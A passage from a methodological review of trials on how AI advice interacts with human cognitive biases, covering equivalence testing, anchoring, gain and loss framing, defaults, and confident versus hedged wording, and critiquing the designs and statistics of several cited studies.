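| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | Significant | Passes | Passes |

The top row is the dangerous case, because the ordinary test detects no difference even though the true difference could be 11 points. In the bottom row, beliefs do differ between the versions, but by too little to matter under either margin. A failed equivalence test means only that the data can't rule out a difference larger than the margin.

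Researchers have to fix the margin before anyone sees the data, since someone who has seen the interval can always choose a margin that contains it. A narrower margin also requires more readers. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires about 430 readers per version for a margin of 5 points, and about 1,190 for a margin of 3.

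### How much of the gap content could explain

Whether 5 points is a reasonable margin depends on how much a belief affects the choice. Suppose 60% of participants accept the advice in one version and 52% in the other, a gap of 8 points. Suppose also that each extra point of belief that the rate will last raises acceptance by 0.4 points. At the upper edge of the interval, the difference in belief could explain

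4.8 × 0.4 = 1.9 points

of the gap, leaving about 6 for the wording to explain in some other way. The best estimate of the belief difference, 1.5 points, would explain only 0.6. This is a *sensitivity analysis*, a calculation of how far a conclusion depends on an assumption that might be wrong. Run backwards, it also gives a margin. If the researcher will tolerate at most 2 points from content, the margin is 2/0.4, or 5 points.

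The figure of 0.4 needs evidence too. It's better to estimate it by changing the belief directly than by comparing participants who already hold different beliefs, because optimists may both expect the rate to last and be keen to save. For example, researchers could tell some people that the bank has rarely cut its rates and others that it often has, then measure both belief and choice. If the true figure were 0.8, content could explain 3.8 points of the gap. The figure would have to be about 1.7 for content to explain all 8 points.

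The gap is also an estimate. If its interval starts at 4 points, the least favourable case leaves only about 2 points for the wording to explain. Small differences in belief can also add up. If four separate beliefs had the same interval and the same influence on the choice, content could explain up to 7.7 points, nearly the whole gap. All four are unlikely to be at the edges of their intervals at once, but their combined effect may not be negligible even if each passes its own equivalence test.

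The direction of a difference in belief matters as well as its size. If people accept the advice more often in the version that makes them *less* confident about the rate, their lower confidence can't explain the gap in acceptance and probably makes it smaller.

### Telling participants that chance picked the words

One way to find out whether information leakage affects choices is to add a group who read a notice before the advice:

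> A computer picked one of two wordings of this advice at random, with equal chances. Both wordings state the same facts.

The trial then has four groups, one for each combination of wording and notice. Anyone who believes the notice has no reason to treat the wording as a clue. If the gap is still 8 points among these people, inference from the wording probably doesn't explain it. If it falls to 3, inference might explain the other 5. The notice should give the odds, which the description of the lottery in Dafoe and colleagues' childcare study left out.

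However, the notice also draws attention to the wording. Someone who reads that another version exists may work out what it says, convert $5 a day into $150 a month and stop responding to the daily figure. The gap then shrinks because the notice has reduced a bias, but it would also shrink if the notice had removed an inference. A gap that persists despite the notice is therefore easier to interpret than one that shrinks.

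A better comparison group would be told that two wordings exist but not how the computer chose between them. Both groups would then pay similar attention to the wording, although some people in the comparison group would guess that the choice was random. A belief check could show whether participants understood and believed the notice. The design also needs a large sample, since detecting a 5-point fall in the gap with 80% power takes about 3,140 people in each of the four groups.

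### Beliefs that no check covers

More participants can narrow the interval around a difference in belief, but no sample can shrink it to zero. Researchers can also only ask about beliefs that they or their simulated readers have thought of. If nobody asked participants whether they think the adviser earns a commission, a sensitivity analysis based on beliefs about the interest rate and the fees doesn't bound the effect of that belief.

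Averages can also be equal even when beliefs moved in opposite directions, and comparing the spread of answers would often, but not always, show this. A researcher can reasonably claim that average beliefs about the rate differ by less than 5 points and that this difference could account for at most 2 points of the gap. The data can't support the stronger claim that the two texts give every reader the same information.

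## Numbers as anchors, and the order of information

Information equivalence is especially hard when the bias trigger is a number, because a number in advice is usually informative. *Anchoring* is the tendency for people's estimates to move toward a number they have just considered, even an irrelevant one. In Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 demonstration, participants watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number. They said whether African countries made up more or less than that percentage of the United Nations, and then estimated the true percentage. *The Effect of Depth of Processing and Delay on the Anchoring Effect* explains that the wheel looked random, but the researchers had rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. The median estimate was 25% for participants who saw 10 and 45% for those who saw 65.

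### Why anchors work

One explanation is insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move away from it, and stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything from 25% to 45% plausible will stop at 25% if they start at 10 and at 45% if they start at 65.

The other main explanation is selective recall. To decide whether the share could be as high as 65%, people look for reasons it might be, such as how many African countries they can name. Those reasons are still on their minds when they make their own estimate.

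Adjustment and selective recall probably both occur, since each explains some of the evidence better. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which Strack and Mussweiler asked when Einstein first visited the United States, using anchors as implausible as 1215 and 1992. Such anchors still shift estimates, which favours adjustment, since nobody can recall a reason to think Einstein travelled in 1215. But people take longer to produce an estimate after an implausible anchor. This fits selective recall, because they can reject 1215 without thinking about Einstein's life and only then start recalling facts about it.

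### When the number is evidence

Suppose a homeowner guesses that a repair will cost $2,000, and an AI says $3,000. If both estimates are right on average and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the AI's figure a weight of

(homeowner's error)² / [(homeowner's error)² + (AI's error)²],

where each error is the standard deviation of that source's errors. If the two are equally accurate, the weight is 0.5 and the homeowner should settle on $2,500. If the AI's errors are half as large, the weight is 0.8 and the best estimate is $2,800. A large move toward the AI's figure is therefore not a sign of bias in itself.

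This is a problem for the usual anchoring design. If one group reads "about $3,000" and another reads "about $1,000" from the same adviser, they have received different evidence, so the comparison is between advice with different content, as in the pension experiment by Choi and colleagues.

### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced the standard measure of anchoring in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), 53 Berkeley students first estimated 15 quantities without anchors. The researchers used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for another 103 students, who said whether each quantity was higher or lower than the anchor and then estimated it. The *anchoring index* is

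(median estimate after high anchor − median estimate after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor).

With anchors of 20 and 60 and median estimates of 34 and 46, the index is 12/40, or 0.30. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did. The index for the wheel of fortune is 20/55, or about 0.36.

The group without anchors also shows which anchor had more influence. If its median in the example were 38, the high anchor would have moved estimates by 8 of a possible 22 points (0.36) and the low anchor by 4 of a possible 18 (0.22).

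However, the index doesn't measure whether the influence was justified. If everyone gave the number a weight of 0.3, the average estimates would differ by 30% of the gap between the anchors, whether people were foolishly following a random number from a wheel or cautiously using good advice.

### Taking the evidence out of the number

One solution is to use a number that participants can see is random. In an experiment described in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), Englich and colleagues (2006) had legal professionals toss two dice before deciding on a sentence. The sentences moved toward the number on the dice, a shift that can't be defended as a use of evidence. But participants have to believe that the number is random, and some may suspect that a researcher wouldn't show them a meaningless one. *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness* (Ioannidis, 2023) addressed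 this by varying how much people learned about how the anchor was chosen before they valued goods. People who know more about how it was chosen have less reason to treat it as a hint.

A trial can also give the same number two different sources. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, did this with language models as the respondents. The anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5, and the prompt attributed them either to an unrelated random number generator or to a reliable reference source. Jhang calculated an index for each source on a logarithmic scale, which suits quantities of very different sizes:

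[ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

For the example above, this gives ln(46/34)/ln(60/20), or about 0.28. In a trial with people, an index of 0.1 for the random source would be fairly clear evidence of bias. If the index for an AI adviser were 0.5, the extra 0.4 would be the effect of the source, but some of that could still be excessive trust.

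*Trusting the AI rather than the expert?* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) varied the stated source of the numbers shown to human participants. Just before the 2024 Olympics, 273 people estimated teams' chances of winning football, handball and field hockey matches. For each match, they saw either no number or a probability labelled as coming from an AI or a human expert. The researchers derived all the probabilities from betting odds, then shifted them up or down so that the high and low versions were roughly 15 points apart. Comparing the labels shows whether people trust one source more. Comparing high with low numbers doesn't show that participants are biased, because they had reason to think the numbers were informed. The unshifted probabilities were more accurate than the estimates of participants who saw no number, so moving partway toward even a shifted number may have improved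 some forecasts.

A third option is to keep the figures and change their order. *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes an experiment in which students estimated a product without time to calculate it. The median answer was 512 for 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, and 2,250 for the same numbers in descending order. Both products equal 40,320, so the order carries no information about the answer. The students probably multiplied the first few numbers and adjusted upward.

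An AI adviser could similarly introduce a range from either end:

> The repair could cost as little as $2,000 or as much as $6,000.

> The repair could cost as much as $6,000 or as little as $2,000.

Nobody seems to have published a trial of AI advice that varies which end of a range comes first. The two versions would be more closely matched in information than two different estimates, but readers might still infer that the adviser mentions the likelier end first. Adding "most likely $4,000" to both versions would weaken that inference, though it might also give readers a common anchor and shrink the effect.

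### Pathologists and an AI's estimates

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) examined how much experts rely on an AI's numbers in a real medical task. Twenty-eight pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, they repeated the estimates on the same images with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

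The average weight on the AI was 0.51, and it was statistically significantly higher with the countdown (0.54) than without it (0.48). Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression to find the weights on the first estimate and the AI's prediction that best explained the second estimate.

| Estimates included | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 0.44 |
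| No countdown | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second countdown | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| AI closer to the truth than the expert | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| AI further from the truth than the expert | 0.64 | 0.30 |

Rosbach and colleagues interpret these results as a moderate anchoring effect that time pressure strengthens. But the AI was a trained system, and when its prediction and the expert's own estimate were not equally accurate, the AI's was closer to the truth more than half the time. A weight near 0.5 is therefore about what sensible averaging would produce. Rosbach and colleagues also cite research suggesting that a 50% adjustment is generally rational when advice is well intentioned and independent. The experts' average error fell in the round with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it, although practice may have helped because the AI round always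 came second.

The weight of 0.30 on worse advice isn't clear evidence of bias either, since the experts didn't know which predictions were worse. Averaging can help even when the AI is further from the truth than the expert. If the true figure is 50%, the expert says 40% and the AI says 65%, the average is 52.5%, which is closer than either estimate.

The experts also never repeated the task without the AI, so the weights include changes they would have made anyway. The study's version of weight on advice counts any change as reliance on the AI, even a move away from the AI's estimate. An expert who goes from 40% to 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 60% gets a weight of 0.25, whereas the ordinary formula gives −0.5.

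The regression has a related flaw. Both the AI's prediction and a fresh look at the image depend on the true percentage, so the prediction would help explain the second estimate even if every expert had ignored it. In an idealized case, the two human estimates and the AI's prediction are equally accurate, their errors are independent, and the true percentages vary widely. The regression would then give the AI a weight of about 0.5 even if it had no influence. Real experts probably repeat some of their own errors, which would lower that figure, so the AI very likely had some influence, but the study can't show how much. The countdown may also have made the estimates noisier, which could raise the measured weight without making anyone rely more on the AI.

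A trial could measure how much an AI's prediction influences experts by randomly showing some of them the prediction and others the same prediction shifted by ten points. To separate anchoring from the use of evidence, the trial would also need a group that saw the same numbers and knew they were random.

Weights of this size also occur outside pathology and with human advice. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), forecasters gave a single recommendation an estimated weight of 0.65 when it came from an "enterprise" AI, 0.55 when it came from a "personal" AI and 0.55 when it came from a human expert, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. An alternative calculation, which left out cases where the advice was close to the first estimate and capped extreme values, gave 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.44 for the expert. A difference of 0.1 between two studies may therefore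 reflect only different methods of calculation.

### Putting the number first

In *Bias by Necessity*, Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) tested whether an anchor has more influence when it comes before the relevant information. Their 289 participants estimated eight quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi. Each participant saw anchors that were clearly too high or too low, either before or after background information. The study had no AI adviser, but its design suits matched variants because both versions contain the same material.

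Wu and colleagues divided the distance between the estimate and the anchor by the distance between the true value and the anchor, so a lower score means the estimate stayed closer to the anchor. The average score was 0.51 when the anchor came first and 0.68 when it came last. Both explanations of anchoring could account for this difference. People who see the number first may look for support for it in the background information, while people who read the background first may already have an estimate in mind.

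Wu and colleagues attribute their score to Jacowitz and Kahneman, but it isn't the standard index, and their experiment had no group without an anchor. If the true value is 100, the anchor is 20 and someone answers 60, the score is 0.5, even if that person would have answered 60 without the anchor. Random assignment still makes the comparison between positions fair, but the scores don't show how strong anchoring was in either position.

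The reported effect size is also inconsistent with the other results. Wu and colleagues give a difference of 0.52 standard deviations, within the range of 0.35 to 0.55 that they predicted from their theory, but their means and standard deviations imply about 0.79. They also derived the prediction using a scaling constant calibrated from earlier anchoring research, so a match would have supported the theory only weakly. The preregistration is available only on request, which makes it harder to check what they planned.

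Their second experiment, with 175 people, found a larger effect of position when participants had to remember a six-digit number rather than a two-digit one. They also report a correlation of −0.38 between memory capacity and the effect of position, but each participant saw the anchor in only one position, so the effect couldn't be measured for each person. The two experiments justify a more careful trial, but their figures aren't reliable enough to plan it with.

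The timing of advice can matter even when the advice isn't a number. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants followed an AI less when its advice appeared only after they had made a judgment that it contradicted. They kept their correct answers in 84% of cases where the AI wrongly disagreed, and their incorrect answers in 41% of cases where it rightly disagreed. This is a less clean test of order, because participants knew from the mere fact that advice appeared that the AI disagreed with them.

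### From estimates to decisions

An anchor can change people's estimates without changing what they do. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors and Patients*, Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) found that irrelevant anchors had large effects on judgments but none on treatment choices. Holding doctors accountable for their judgments didn't reduce the bias. Choices may have stayed the same because many decisions depend on a threshold. A doctor who treats any patient with a risk above 20% will treat the patient whether the estimate is 30% or 50%.

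One kind of genetic test requires at least 25% tumour cells. In the pathology study, experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of the 560 estimates they made with the AI. The switch corrected an error in 29 cases and introduced one in 38. Some of these switches would probably have happened without the AI, because a small change in an estimate near 25% is enough to cross the threshold.

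Evidence on how other triggers affect decisions is also limited. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study with 369 participants, found that bias-triggering rhetoric moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points when the triggers were pooled, but no single trigger had a statistically significant effect.

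## Gain and loss frames, and default options

Frames are easier to match for information than anchors, because a writer can describe the same figure differently without adding a new one. But some well-known framing experiments changed more than the description.

### Three kinds of frame

Researchers often use a classification that Levin and colleagues published in 1998. The examples here are invented.

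| Frame | What changes | Example | Can the versions be logically equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choice | Whether the outcomes of a safe and a risky option appear as gains or losses | "You keep exactly $200 of the $600" or "You lose exactly $400 of the $600" | Yes, if each version accounts for every outcome |
| Attribute | Whether one feature of an option has a positive or negative label | "The fund made money in 7 of 10 years" or "The fund failed to make money in 3 of 10 years" | Yes, because the figures add up to the total |
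| Goal | Whether the advice stresses the benefit of acting or the cost of not acting | "Paying by Friday saves you $50" or "Paying after Friday costs you $50 more" | Only if both versions make the same comparison |

Goal frames are the hardest to match. "Exercise strengthens your heart" and "a lack of exercise weakens your heart" make different claims, although they sound like the same advice. If an inactive person's heart stayed as it was, the first could be true but the second would be false. Even when two frames are equivalent, people can infer something from which one the speaker chose.

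A neutral version that states both figures may not produce a response halfway between the two frames. In the basketball experiment by Leong and colleagues, people gave an average rating of about 4.2 when they read either "made" or "missed", and about 5.0 when they read both. Those who read both also had an estimate of how typical players perform, so stating both figures may not explain the whole difference.

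### Surgery or radiation

The lung cancer study by McNeil and colleagues, *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), is the classic medical case. The researchers asked 238 patients with other chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose a treatment. Each respondent saw either the survival figures or the mortality figures below.

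| Out of 100 people | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| One year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| Five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, report that 75% chose surgery in the survival frame and 58% in the mortality frame. Tversky and Kahneman's 1986 figures imply 82% and 56%. The two sets of figures may come from different parts of the study, which also varied whether respondents knew the names of the treatments.

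McNeil and colleagues suggested that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths during treatment feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors, which makes surgery look worse in the mortality frame. The gain frame therefore favoured the option with the greater immediate risk, whereas in the disease problem it favoured the sure option, so a designer can't assume that a gain frame always makes people cautious.

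The two versions are logically equivalent, but Macchi and Zulato argue that readers misunderstand the mortality version. In that version, of 100 surgery patients, 10 will die during surgery, 32 will have died by one year and 66 by five years. The later counts include the earlier ones, but some readers added all three and got 108 deaths. The same mistake gives 101 deaths for radiation, so surgery seems to kill more people, although it kills fewer by five years. Readers of the survival version are unlikely to make this mistake, because people who are alive after five years were obviously alive after one.

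Macchi and Zulato repeated the original wording with 150 Italian students, of whom 81.3% chose surgery in the survival frame and 20% in the mortality frame. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too. In a second experiment, the mortality version gave the additional deaths in each period ("22 more", then "34 more"), and the framing effect disappeared, though about 45 students per version were too few to rule out an effect as large as the original 17 points. The 61-point gap in the first experiment was also much larger than McNeil's, so misreading may explain less of the 1982 result. Still, a comprehension question about the total number of deaths would have exposed the misreading before the trial.

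### Framed choices in a chatbot

*Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) tested whether framing and status quo effects depend on the conversation before a choice. Participants first had either a simple or a complex exchange with a chatbot. In the simple exchange, they answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether they liked pop music. In the complex one, they compared four artists, each described relative to earlier ones, and had to remember the details of the fourth. The complex exchange raised ratings of mental demand by 0.85 to 1.08 standard deviations.

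The chatbot then presented a choice without recommending anything, so the study concerns framed information rather than framed advice. The study reports effects on a standard scale for comparing percentages. The table converts these to percentage-point differences between versions, assuming that choices centre on an even split.

| Choice | What differed | After simple exchange | After complex exchange |
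|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue plan for 100 people in a tunnel | "25 people will be saved" or "75 people will die" | 10 | 36 |
| Restaurant | Distance in miles or minutes | 14 | 7 |
| Car or public transport | No note, or a note on carbon emissions | 11 | 28 |
| Road safety budget | Which split was the current one | 38 | 39 |
| Investment | Which stock the person already held | 4 | 2 |
| College job | Which job the person already had | 23 | 28 |

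The study concludes that mental load strengthened two of the framing effects. The pattern is suggestive, but the evidence is weaker than the paper implies because the conclusion is based on confidence intervals about half as wide as they should be for groups of roughly 45 people. With groups that small, the p-value is about 0.08 for the increase from 10 to 36 points in the tunnel problem and about 0.25 for the increase in the transport problem.

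Only the tunnel problem is a conventional pair of equivalent gain and loss frames. The restaurant problem changes the unit, although it also gives the bus's average speed, so readers can convert miles into minutes. In the transport problem, one group gets a note with information that the other doesn't, and the note contains an error. It equates a saving of 9 kg of carbon dioxide a day with more than 21,700 kg a year, but the correct yearly figure is about 3,300 kg. People who switched to public transport after reading the note may have been responding sensibly to incorrect information.

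In the second half of the study, the researchers gave language models each participant's demographic details and conversation, and asked them to choose as that person would. Models from the GPT-4 family matched the human patterns better than GPT-5 or the open-source models did. Zhang and colleagues instead asked models framed questions and had them answer for themselves. Both results show how well models can imitate biased choices, but neither shows how people respond to AI advice.

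### Framed recommendations

An earlier hiring experiment did frame an AI's assessment. In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) recruited 750 people to decide which job candidates to interview. Participants saw each candidate's grades, experience and test score, along with a prediction such as "80% probability of success" or "20% probability of failure". A neutral group saw both figures. The predictions came from a simple statistical model with 83% accuracy, not from a chatbot.

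The frame had no statistically significant effect on how often participants agreed with the AI (p = 0.307). Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other information about the candidates may have weakened the effect. The outcome measure may also have hidden an effect. Agreement meant inviting candidates whom the AI gave at least a 50% chance of success and rejecting the rest. If the word "failure" made people less willing to invite anyone, agreement would fall for the stronger candidates and rise for the weaker ones, and the two changes could cancel out. The share of candidates invited would have been a better measure. In addition, fewer than half of the participants passed both attention checks.

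*Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) found that presentation mattered. Its 529 participants chose among instant coffees or hotels that already matched their stated preferences. A language model explained each recommendation in one of four ways: it mentioned only the person's preferences, added plain sustainability information, framed that information, or linked it to what other people do.

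Adding plain information left choices essentially unchanged. With framing, 69% of people chose a sustainable option, and with the social norm 67% did, both significantly more than in the preference-only group. This design separates the effect of adding content from the effect of presenting it differently. But the social norm adds information about what others choose, so the framed version is the better candidate for an information-matched comparison with the plain one. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 130 people across both domains, enough to reliably detect gaps of about 17 percentage points, so the studies could have missed a modest effect of plain information. Plain information did improve people's ratings of the explanations, so a trial that measured only opinions of the advice would have been misleading about its influence on choices.

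### Why people keep a default

A *default* is what happens if a person does nothing. In the earlier hypothetical trial of two savings accounts, moving the app's tick from one account to the other changed the share of people who chose each account by 14 percentage points. People might keep the ticked account for at least three reasons.

One reason people keep a default is effort, since switching takes a click and some attention. They may also see the default as an endorsement, assuming that whoever set it thinks it is the better choice. The default can also become a reference point, so that giving up the preselected option feels like a loss that the alternative has to make up for. *Default pull*, an experimental paper on defaults, draws similar distinctions and separates inattention from the time or money that switching takes.

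McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein (2006), in *Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults*, tested the endorsement explanation in four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played policymakers and chose a default. Those who were willing to donate their organs, and thought others should, were more likely to choose the default that made people donors unless they opted out. Participants also inferred that a policymaker who set this default was more likely to be a donor and to think people ought to donate.

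People tend to set defaults they favour, so readers can reasonably treat a default as a recommendation. Two versions with different defaults can therefore give readers different evidence about which option is better, even when the options, prices and terms are identical. This matters less if both versions already include the advice "choose account A", although a default tick next to account B would then contradict the text.

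People also draw conclusions about policymakers' attitudes when there is no default. *People make inferences from policy decisions regarding default options*, a preregistered replication and extension with 602 Americans, found this by adding a group with no default. Participants saw having no default as more similar to a default of not enrolling than to a default of enrolling. An unticked box may therefore be a reasonable neutral version for a yes-or-no choice, but a trial should check what people infer from it.

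A trial could separate the three reasons by removing them one at a time. Suppose the gap falls from 14 to 9 points when everyone has to click to confirm their choice, and then to 3 when the app also explains that a coin toss decided which account was ticked. Effort would account for about 5 points and endorsement for about 6, leaving 3 for the reference point or anything else. These shares would depend on the order of removal if the reasons interact. For example, someone who reads the tick as a recommendation may make less effort to compare the accounts.

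The chatbot study's status quo choices also mix these reasons. The current road safety budget is some evidence of what experts consider sensible, and keeping a college job avoids a move across the country. In the investment problem, where taxes and broker fees for switching were described as insignificant, the status quo had no clear effect. This is consistent with the idea that people often keep the current option for practical reasons, but a single scenario can't establish it.

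### When people must consult the AI

Access to AI advice can have a default too. In August 2025, the Behavioural Insights Team, a research company, ran an online trial with 3,793 adults from the United Kingdom and the United States (*How does LLM use affect decision-making?*, 2025). One group had no AI, and another could click to chat with an assistant based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Shown" group got easier access, and a "Reflective" group used an assistant that asked questions instead of giving answers.

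BIT's summary says that the Shown group saw advice by default, but the methods section says that participants in this group had to send the assistant a message before answering. The trial therefore compared optional with compulsory use more than it tested a default.

Each scenario had two versions, and the table gives the gap between them, calculated from BIT's regression results. The first three rows are in percentage points, and the last row shows the shift in the median estimate.

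| Bias and scenario | No AI | Click | Shown | Reflective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost: keeping a paid-for hotel room when a better room is free | 29 | 23 | 16 | 24 |
| Outcome bias: abandoning the more reliable route after one bad trip | 32 | 26 | 10 | 25 |
| Decoy: fewer people choosing the cheap subscription when a poor-value one is on the list | 10 | 18 | 30 | 17 |
| Anchoring: daily births in the US after seeing 100 or 50,000 | 23,600 | 9,600 | 800 | 19,600 |

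In the Shown group, the gaps for sunk cost, outcome bias and anchoring were significantly smaller than without AI. (In BIT's chart, the anchoring shift is about 2,000, not 800.) The anchoring shift was also significantly smaller in the Click group. The decoy had a significantly larger effect in both the Click and Shown groups than without AI. BIT's testing suggested that the assistant sometimes identified the decoy correctly and then recommended the option the decoy was meant to promote.

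In a fifth scenario, people judged whether it is acceptable to kill one person to save five, either by switching a train to another track or by pushing someone in front of the train. They accepted the switch much more often than the push. The Reflective assistant narrowed this gap from about 71 to 56 points among people who saw the switch first, perhaps by encouraging them to compare the two cases.

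These reductions don't show that people reasoned better. The median estimate after the low anchor was about 600 births a day without AI and about 8,800 in the Shown group, close to the true figure of 9,900. The assistant had probably just supplied a good estimate. When BIT later gave participants new sunk-cost and decoy problems without AI, the groups did not differ significantly.

The sunk-cost versions also differed in future cost. One group had paid $300 for the hotel room, while the other had paid $30 and still owed $270. The second group would save $270 by moving to the free room, so part of the 29-point gap was sensible.

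Dropout is another serious problem. In the group without AI, 94% finished, compared with 83% in the Click group, 70% in the Shown group and 65% in the Reflective group. BIT calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the people who dropped out, some of the results could shrink substantially or reverse. The assistant also generated its answers live, so the trial measures the effect of using that AI, not the effect of wording the same content differently.

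### Instructions and descriptions

An AI adviser can tell people what to do or only describe what it has found. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) compared these two kinds of advice in *Mitigating the Impact of Biased Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Decision-Making*. They asked 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts to read summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline and decide whether to send medical help or the police. Without AI advice, the decisions showed no bias by race or religion. When a biased AI told participants what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI instead flagged a risk of violence, their decisions remained unbiased.

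The result is a good reason to be careful with direct instructions from systems that may be biased. But "call the police" and "this call shows a risk of violence" are not matched variants. The instruction gives no reason for calling the police. The flag gives a possible reason but doesn't name an action, so someone could believe there is a risk of violence and still think a medical team would handle the call better.

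BIT's Reflective group has a similar problem. Its gaps were much closer than the Shown group's to those of the group without AI, but its assistant was told to withhold answers, which removed content as well as changing the tone.

A closer match would state both the finding and the recommended action in each version:

> This call shows a risk of violence. Call the police, which is what the guidelines recommend in such cases.

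> This call shows a risk of violence. The guidelines recommend calling the police in such cases.

Both versions contain the same finding and the same rule, but only the first includes an instruction to act. A reader might still infer that the first adviser is more certain that the guidelines suit this caller, so a belief check should cover that inference.

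## Confident and hedged wording

Variants that differ in confidence are harder to match for information than variants that differ in framing or defaults, because an adviser's confidence is often evidence about whether the advice is right. If a chatbot is right more often when it writes "definitely" than when it writes "possibly", a careful reader should be more willing to follow advice that contains "definitely", and researchers would be wrong to record this as a bias.

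### When confidence is evidence

An adviser is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, give the usual measure of miscalibration, the expected calibration error:

ECE = E[ |E[Y | p] − p| ]

Here p is the confidence, and Y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The formula takes the gap between confidence and accuracy at each confidence level, then averages the gaps, weighting each gap by how often the adviser uses that level.

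Stated confidence helps people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it *discriminates*, meaning it tends to be higher for right answers. Calibration alone doesn't ensure this. An adviser who is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every answer has a calibration error of zero, but gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

### Three designs

Researchers can vary an adviser's confidence in three ways, and only some of them keep the information the same.

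| Design | What tone reveals to a reader who knows how the researcher chose it | Information-matched? |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions state the same probability in different words | Nothing, because the number already gives the chance | Yes, if readers accept the number |
| Tone is independent of whether the advice is right | Nothing | For that reader, but perhaps not for actual participants |
| Hedges appear mainly on wrong answers | That hedged advice is probably wrong | No |

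A pair with the same stated probability might look like this:

> I'm confident about this one. Account A has a 70% chance of paying more than account B, so I'd choose A.

> I'm not sure about this one. Account A has a 70% chance of paying more than account B, so I'd choose A.

Readers could still infer from the wording how reliable the 70% estimate is. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) separates the likelihood of an event from the uncertainty around that likelihood. An estimate of 70% based on a thousand similar savers is more certain than one based on ten, and "I'm not sure" could suggest the smaller sample. Giving the source of the estimate in both versions would make this inference less likely.

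Participants who don't know that tone is independent of correctness may reasonably believe the confident advice more, just as patients could draw conclusions from a frame chosen by coin toss. If hedges do mark wrong answers, the confident and hedged versions carry different evidence, and a careful reader should respond to them differently.

### An adviser who is right 70% of the time in either tone

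Suppose an AI writes "definitely" in half of its answers and "I think" in the other half, and is right 70% of the time in both. The word "definitely" then carries no information about whether an answer is right. But suppose a reader is used to people who are right 90% of the time when they say "definitely" and 60% of the time when they say "I think". If the reader applies those rates to the AI, they will overestimate the accuracy of the confident answers by 20 percentage points and underestimate the accuracy of the hedged ones by 10, an expected calibration error of 15 points.

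Trusting confident wording too much can be expensive. If following right advice gains $100 and following wrong advice loses $300, advice is worth following only when it has more than a 75% chance of being right. A reader who thinks "definitely" means a 90% chance follows all advice worded that way, expecting to gain 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = $60 each time. If that advice is actually right 70% of the time, the reader instead loses an average of $20 (0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20). The reader also ignores all advice that begins with "I think", which happens to be the right decision. A trial of such readers would find that tone completely determined their choices.

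People who get feedback would correct the mistake fairly quickly. Suppose a reader starts with even odds on whether the AI's "definitely" means 90% or 70%, and then sees that seven of ten confident answers were right. That record is about 4.6 times as likely from an adviser who is right 70% of the time as from one who is right 90% of the time, so the reader should now be 82% sure that "definitely" means 70%.

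### Hedges placed at random

In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges that were unrelated to whether an answer was correct. Their preregistered experiment had 404 American crowdworkers answer eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers that the researchers had collected in July 2023 from Copilot in Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of these groups, a random half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems like") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like").

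| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy, while impersonal hedges produced smaller changes that were not significant. But the two hedged groups did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so the experiment doesn't establish that wording a hedge in the first person rather than impersonally affects people's answers.

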